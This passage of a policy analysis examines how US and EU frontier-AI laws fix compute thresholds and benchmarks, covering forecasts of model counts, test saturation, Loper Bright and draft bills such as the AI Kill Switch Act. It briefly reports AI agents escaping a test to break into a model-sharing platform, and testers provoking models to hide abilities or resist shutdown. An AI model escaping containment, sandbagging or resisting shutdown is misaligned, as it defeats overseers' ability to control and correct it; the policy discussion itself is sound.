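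On 4 December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Members had not agreed on whether federal rules should displace state ones or whether the Senate should have a new AI committee. AVERI's policy director, Nat Purser, was more optimistic than a year earlier, partly because the state laws had increased pressure on Washington.

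### How the conditions for a rigid rule fit this record

The earlier cases suggested that distrust, a visible incident, divided government, legislative capacity and missed agency deadlines make rigid rules more likely. The last condition hardly applied in 2026, because Congress had set no agency deadlines for frontier models.

Distrust was widespread but split between the companies and the executive. Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren distrusted the companies, which points towards fixed limits and bans. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines, written findings and exclusive emergency procedure suit a Congress that distrusts the executive. Yet Trahan and Obernolte gave the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, whose department had just used an older power without published criteria. Trahan defended the choice on the grounds that Commerce, unlike the national security agencies, would work in public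 view. Most Republican leaders did not distrust either the companies or the executive strongly enough to bring a bill to the floor.

The Hugging Face breach is fairly good evidence that a visible incident is not enough to get a bill through Congress. Members introduced two bipartisan bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure, but neither had reached the floor more than four months later. The breach killed nobody and began in a test that most people had never heard of, whereas contamination at Love Canal and Times Beach forced whole neighbourhoods to leave.

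Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses throughout 2026, so the year offers little evidence about how divided government affects the content of a law. The first response to the election fits the theory, since Trahan moved towards stricter federal duties and stronger state powers after her party won. But the election also made Obernolte's support less certain, and Trump can still veto the bill.

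Congress had more expertise than critics often assume. Obernolte has a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, and the emergency procedure in his bill is detailed and mostly coherent. But the introduced text also has elementary mistakes, such as directing the Under Secretary to adjust the threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", although section 2 has only numbered paragraphs. Committees disputed who should handle AI, and some incoming chairs lobbied against a select panel that might take work from them.

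The agency's limited capacity may be a bigger problem. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the new Under Secretary's duties, which would include licensing verifiers, reviewing every incident report and advising on emergency orders. The bill would require an office that does not exist yet to issue three major sets of rules within 180 days. CAISI, the nearest existing body, was already short of money and stable leadership.

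Congress moved faster on advanced chips. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026. The same month, a scandal broke over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer accused of helping China obtain restricted chips.

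Members of both parties responded by trying to write export limits into the annual defence bill. One proposal, a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Commerce had issued an interim rule on remote access on 16 November, but lawmakers kept pushing for a statute. Speaker Johnson, who wanted AI companies to police themselves, supported adding chip restrictions, as did the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries.

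Members of both parties distrusted Commerce in this case, and they had licensing records to support their distrust. A ban on selling a class of chips to one country is also easier to write than a test for a dangerous model. The defence bill mattered at least as much, because Congress passes one every year. Sponsors of the chip limits did not have to win separate floor time, and a president who objects to one provision has to veto military spending to stop it. By 1 December, lawmakers were circulating revised language for four chip bills, while Trahan had not published the text of her federal floor.

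## 2023 to 2026: what oversight loses when thresholds and tests are fixed in law

A law that limits chip exports can refer to a chip's published specifications, which don't change after manufacture. Legislators have no comparable measure of how dangerous a frontier model is. They have mostly used training computation, and some would like to use test scores, but the link between either measure and what a model can do changes from year to year. If a statute fixes the measure, officials cannot adjust it and may end up overseeing too many models or the wrong ones.

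### The number of models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed fixed computing thresholds by the end of 2028. They first projected that the total computation used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of estimates of 3.4 and 6.3. They assumed developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training computation between large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

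| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, made a similar projection a month later. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms.

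The two forecasts agree fairly well, but both rely on Epoch's database of notable models. Kumar and Manning checked their method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and their 90% intervals contained every actual count. They had fitted the method to data from those same years, so this is weaker support than a test on new data would be. They also point out that some of these models will never come under the European or American rules, for example because their developers release them only in China.

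The median forecast is that about 17 models will pass 10^26 operations of training compute in 2026 and 34 in 2028. An agency with staff to examine 15 new models a year would already be behind in 2026, and each year it would spend more of its time on models no longer near the frontier. The American state laws reduce this problem by limiting most duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, whose number should grow more slowly than the number of models.

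Outsiders also find it hard to tell which models exceed a threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. Where developers published too little, it often estimated computation from benchmark scores, and in tests these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An outsider using this method might easily put Heron, at 1.2 × 10^26, anywhere from 5.5 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^26. A regulator without access to Larkfield's records would have to take the company's word on whether Heron exceeded the threshold.

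### GPT-5 and the weakening link with capability

A computing threshold can also miss the most capable models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as its new flagship. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than it used for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

Developers once used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as for the post-training that follows. In late 2024 they found post-training methods that teach a model to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can get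 the same result with $20 million of pre-training, with post-training spending unchanged. A cut of that size would take a model from the American threshold down to about the European one.

Epoch's database put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right and GPT-5 used less, OpenAI's flagship was below the 10^26 threshold that California enacted the month after GPT-5's release. But Epoch's figure was estimated from benchmark scores, and if it was too low by a factor of 2.2, GPT-4.5 used 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Epoch expected training computation to rise again, because developers could not keep expanding post-training so fast without enlarging their total training budgets. Training computation may therefore have been a poor guide for only a year or two, but several governments were choosing their thresholds in those years.

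Developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computation when it is in use, called inference. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold regime it reviews counts training computation, and none attaches a duty to inference. In its illustrative example, an ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away, but only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. If Larkfield built Heron the second way, the model would fall below even the European threshold, and only the Commission's power to designate individual models could bring it under the stricter duties.

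*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models as further ways to get around a threshold. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

The definition of training computation is becoming less clear too. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether it includes the computation used to generate artificial training data, or a run that failed and had to start again. Suppose Larkfield trains the smaller Heron with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, partly on text that another model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to write. Heron exceeds 10^26 FLOP only if the computation used to write the text counts. If the statutes do not settle this, two states with the same threshold could reach different answers.

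### Tests that a law might have named

If legislators had used a test instead, it might have become outdated quickly. In July 2025 Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 extremely hard mathematics problems, of which the best model solved about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated about 14 months after launching it.

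New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. If the act had required extra safeguards for any model that solved half of Tier 4, the test would have been saturated before the requirement applied to anyone. The rule would still have covered the leading models, but it could not have distinguished between them, and it would also have covered cheaper models as they caught up.

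Courts might also have had to decide which version of FrontierMath Tier 4 the legislature meant. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. An agency could have adopted the corrected set by notice, but a statute that named the original 50 problems would have needed an amendment.

A test from METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, would have become outdated even faster. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It introduced its current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. By 8 May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few tasks that long. If a law had used the suite to restrict models with a time horizon above 24 hours, then within about 14 weeks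 of the suite's release, regulators could not have reliably told which models were over the limit.

METR also corrected its method in March, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. A model previously measured at 11 hours could have dropped to 8.8. A law with a ten-hour threshold would then have covered the model's developer in February but not in April, even though the model hadn't changed.

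These two examples are not a fair sample, since both are well known partly because models outgrew them so quickly. Neither organization designed its test for use in a statute, and mathematical skill is at most an indirect sign of danger. But replacing tests is normal in this field. When Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with that from GPT-4 to GPT-5, it used benchmarks prominent in each period because no single benchmark measures long-term progress.

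### Sixty-four-fold growth in one term

Members of the House serve for two years. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every d months, it grows over a term by a factor of

2^(24/d).

If the length doubles every four months, close to the estimates that Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic gave in mid-2026, it doubles six times in a term and grows 64-fold. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, but about seven months for the whole period since 2019.

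| Doubling time | Growth in two years | A model that starts with one-hour tasks ends with tasks of |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 256-fold | 256 hours, more than six working weeks |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 64 hours, eight working days |
| 7 months | 11-fold | 11 hours |
| 12 months | 4-fold | 4 hours |

A 64-fold increase in task length does not make a model 64 times as dangerous. METR's tasks are mainly in software and related research, and the time horizon is based on a success rate of only 50%. A model that fails half the time may be useless to an attacker who gets one chance but more than good enough for one who can try a hundred times. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. The trend may also slow.

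The calculation shows why a limit that legislators set with today's models in mind may make little sense by the end of their term. But a procedural rule, such as a duty to report an incident within 72 hours, works just as well after six doublings as before.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Hugging Face breach

A bill's wording can fail even sooner than a numerical threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach that its sponsors used to promote it, because it excludes incidents in structured testing and the breach began inside a test. The sponsors could not have had the breach in mind when they drafted this exclusion, since Hugging Face first disclosed it three days after the date on their draft, as Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes.

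The exclusion is sensible because testers deliberately provoke models into hiding their abilities or resisting shutdown, and a developer that had to report every such case might test less. The drafters seem to have assumed that anything that begins in a test stays within it. Homeland Security could argue that red-teaming, as the U.S. House draft defines it, ends when a model leaves its controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft does not define, and OpenAI could have relied on that phrase.

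The bill's revenue test counts a system's earnings in the previous calendar year, so it might have excluded OpenAI too. At least one of the models in the breach was unreleased. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) identifies another as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale but had earned nothing in 2025. Homeland Security would have had to argue that the covered system was OpenAI's whole ChatGPT service rather than the individual models.

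The bill lets the department fix only one of these faults. The department's yearly updates to the definitions of a covered company and a covered system could replace the revenue test or extend coverage to unreleased models, but they could not change the definition of a covered incident. The exclusion for testing would stay until Congress amended it, and without a covered incident the department could neither demand a report nor order a shutdown. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes the reports and forensic records as a way to learn from failures, but OpenAI would have had a good argument for withholding both after the most instructive failure of the summer.

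### Recovering discretion after Loper Bright

Until 2024, an agency could often have solved this kind of problem by interpreting the law. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, Homeland Security could have issued a rule saying that structured testing ends once a model reaches a computer outside the test, and judges would have had to accept that reading if it was reasonable.

The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) explains that courts now decide for themselves what an ambiguous federal statute means. OpenAI and the department would each argue for a reading, and the judge would choose the better one. An agency can therefore no longer rely on vague wording to give it flexibility that Congress left out.

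While the Supreme Court was considering whether to end Chevron deference, Justice Elena Kagan asked what would happen if Congress passed a sweeping AI law with "all kinds of delegations" to agencies, according to WatersTechnology's *Chevron’s absence leaves questions for elusive AI regulation in US*. Congress can still pass such a law. Tech Policy Press' *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation* points out that courts have stopped deferring to agencies only where the delegation is ambiguous. The Kill Switch Act delegates clearly in its cost threshold, which depends on the price of cloud computing "as determined by the Secretary". Similar words after "structured testing" would have given the department the power it lacked.

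Drafters therefore have to predict which terms will need adjusting. Bloomberg Law's *AI Congressional Action Threatened by Supreme Court Chevron Blow* describes the Loper Bright ruling as making it more important for Congress to write AI laws quickly and specifically, which it has seldom managed with technology. Delegation also has limits. JD Supra's *The Loper Decision & Future of AI Regulation* mentions Article I of the Constitution, which gives legislative power to Congress. Crowell & Moring note that under the major questions doctrine, courts were already requiring clear authorization for the most consequential rules before the ruling.

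The practical effect may still be modest. In Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, Dean Ball observed that the Supreme Court had not used *Chevron* to decide a case since 2016, and that the ruling overturning it does not govern how state agencies read state laws. The ruling therefore does not affect how New York's new AI office reads state law. Federal judges also still give weight to an agency's technical findings, such as how many programs Heron broke.

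*Loper Bright* also restrains executive discretion, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading when it stretches an old statute to cover AI. The ruling might help less against an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received. The Court based it on the Administrative Procedure Act, and most of that act's judicial review provisions do not apply to the 2018 export statute.

### Whether binding rules make companies share less

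Supporters of voluntary testing often say that a developer will show more to a partner than to a regulator. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue more narrowly that if a law applies only to models with a dangerous property, developers have a reason not to look for that property. For example, if Larkfield became subject to a law once its own tests showed that Heron breaks more than 5% of the programs, it could stay outside the law by testing less thoroughly.

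Ball and Ramakrishnan offer no data for this argument about incentives. It is also an objection only to duties triggered by test results, not to binding rules in general. Larkfield would gain much less by not testing if its duties applied whatever the tests found.

The events of 2026 do not show whether a legal duty makes developers disclose more than they would voluntarily. The EU's AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it insufficient, and the Commission learned of some incidents from the press, but nobody knows what the companies would have handed over without a legal duty. Both companies also publicly disclosed embarrassing escapes in July, while California's reporting law was in force. A better test would compare what a developer gave Britain's institute voluntarily with what it gave the AI Office under the AI Act for the same model, but governments and companies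 keep most of those records private.

Legislators can draft laws that encourage companies to be candid with officials. The Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' nonpublic reports from freedom-of-information laws, though this would also keep the public from learning what officials were told. The department would count voluntary disclosure in a company's favour when setting a penalty, and a company would have 30 days to correct a minor violation without being in breach.

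### What fixed rules secure

The strongest reason to accept that thresholds and tests fixed in law will become somewhat outdated is that a statute outlasts the officials who apply it. An executive order may not, as the loss of the reporting duty in Biden's order showed.

Fixed rules also let developers know the criteria in advance. Larkfield can calculate before it trains Heron whether a 10^26 threshold will apply, but in June 2026 no developer could have done the same for a "Mythos-like" capability. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that a clear statute would help innovation as well as safety, because predictable rules are easier to comply with.

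The same statutory text applies to every developer that meets the threshold, including one that has quarrelled with the Pentagon. Officials can still enforce it selectively, but a company can then point to a competitor that did the same thing and faced no action. A written criterion also helps courts, because a judge can check an agency's order against it. Since *Loper Bright*, judges give less weight to the agency's own reading of the criterion.

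A statute can lack any of these advantages. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would bar most court challenges to a provisional order. A durable statute can also preserve a mistake, as the Delaney clause did with pesticides for 38 years.

Most of these benefits come from rules about procedure, such as who decides, on what published grounds, how soon, and with what right of appeal. Because the numbers and tests are the parts that go out of date, a legislature can fix the procedure in law and make the measurements easier to change, as long as the current measurement is always public.

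### Seven ways to keep a statute current

The most direct remedy is to let an agency change the threshold. The EU's delegated acts let the Commission change the 10^25 threshold in about three to six months. If task length doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold in that time, compared with 64-fold in a congressional term. But an agency that opposes the law can misuse this power by raising the threshold until the law covers nobody. The FRONTIER Act leaves this risk open because it lets Commerce raise the threshold, and it never lets Commerce lower the threshold to cover more models.

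Congress could avoid relying on an agency by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule for every model within a factor of ten of that run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and both versions of Heron would be covered. If another company then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 and both versions would no longer be covered, although neither had become safer. Officials would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer might keep secret.

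Minimum standards protect against a hostile agency. A statute could forbid the release of any model that breaks more than 10% of an official set of programs and let the agency lower the limit to 5%, but not raise it to 20%. But if the danger turned out to be smaller than legislators thought, the agency would have to enforce a limit it knew to be too strict, as the EPA had to with some pesticides.

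An expiry date means legislators must revisit a rule or lose it. The June 2026 draft of the federal bill would have displaced state laws for only three years, long enough for nine doublings at four months each. But expiry dates help a rule's opponents, because 41 senators can block a renewal by filibuster. They are therefore better suited to powers that would be dangerous if they lasted, such as emergency orders or limits on the states, than to basic duties to test and report.

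Scheduled review takes little effort, but it isn't enough on its own. California's legislature can ignore the yearly recommendations on definitions that SB 53 requires, though they are still useful as a public record that a threshold has gone out of date. A review also has to cover the right terms. The Kill Switch Act provides for a yearly update of two definitions but not the third.

A law can set defaults that take effect automatically if an agency fails to act, though they would not ensure that the agency's new test was any good. A modern version of the statutory hammers of 1984 could require an agency to replace a test within six months of most leading models passing it. If the agency missed the deadline, developers would need an outside auditor's approval before each release, so they would press the agency to write a better test. A milder default would keep state laws in force until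 their federal replacements were ready, as AVERI proposed for the FRONTIER Act.

Emergency powers can cover events that nobody foresaw if the criteria are wide enough. Neither House bill would clearly have supported an order after the Hugging Face breach. Under the Kill Switch Act, the department would first have had to overcome the exclusion for testing. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have had to show an imminent catastrophic risk from agents that had broken into a platform for sharing models. Wider criteria would have made an order easier to issue but also given officials more of the freedom they had in June.

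| Remedy | What happens if nobody acts | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated threshold | The old number stays | Computing, cost and revenue figures | A hostile agency can empty the rule |
| Threshold tied to the largest run | The line moves with the frontier | Keeping the number of models manageable | Dangerous older models drop out |
| Minimum standard | The minimum stays | Protection against a lax agency | Too strict if the risk was overstated |
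| Expiry date | The rule ends | Emergency orders, limits on states | A minority can block renewal |
| Scheduled review | Nothing changes | Showing that a rule is out of date | No force of its own |
| Automatic default | A stricter rule applies | Slow or unwilling agencies | The default may be crude |
| Emergency power with criteria | No restriction | Sudden, unforeseen danger | Narrow criteria miss events; wide ones restore discretion |

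### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of the problem by regulating developers instead of models. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect the list of leading companies to change much more slowly than the technology and to be easier for legislators to follow.

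This trigger would have covered OpenAI in July 2026 whether or not the models in the breach were on sale, because Epoch put the company's projected spending on computation for research and development at about $9 billion in 2025. A law of this kind can also address risks that do not come from any one model, such as a dishonest employee or a stolen algorithm. It does not need to define when an updated model becomes a new one, because it can require regular reports from the company.

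However, the trigger determines only who is covered, not which conduct counts, so an exclusion for structured testing would cause the same problem in a law about companies. A spending threshold also becomes outdated. According to Epoch's figures, OpenAI's research compute cost about 1.8 times as much in 2025 as in 2024. A smaller developer that spends $300 million and increases its spending at that rate would cross $1 billion in a little over two years.

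Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections to a law that covers only the biggest spenders. The first is that a company might split its spending between subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and with so few frontier developers such a scheme would be easy to spot. The second, which they take more seriously, is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend far less. Epoch AI estimates that the public will probably have unrestricted access to any new frontier ability within a year. If so, such a law gives officials early warning of a danger but cannot contain it for long. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

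### Moving from principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues propose starting with broad binding principles and adding more specific rules as knowledge improves. They say some requirements could be specific from the start, and that the right level of detail may differ between, for example, the security of model weights and tests for dangerous abilities. They warn that specific rules can go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes.

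The approach assumes that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty in the meantime. Large companies with many lawyers probably can, but the events of June 2026 showed how damaging uncertainty becomes when officials can also stop a release at short notice. A binding principle would need a published procedure for deciding what it requires in a particular case.

It would also need someone with the power to turn principles into rules. Before *Loper Bright*, Congress could have required "reasonable" testing and expected judges to accept an agency's later protocol as a fair reading of the word. Now Congress would have to explicitly authorize the agency to define reasonable testing by rule. A statute for models like Heron might fix the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the right to appeal, require developers to test for serious cyber risk, and authorize an agency to choose the programs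 and the limit once it knew enough. If Congress left out that authorization, the agency could not require a better test, even if it learned a great deal about testing.
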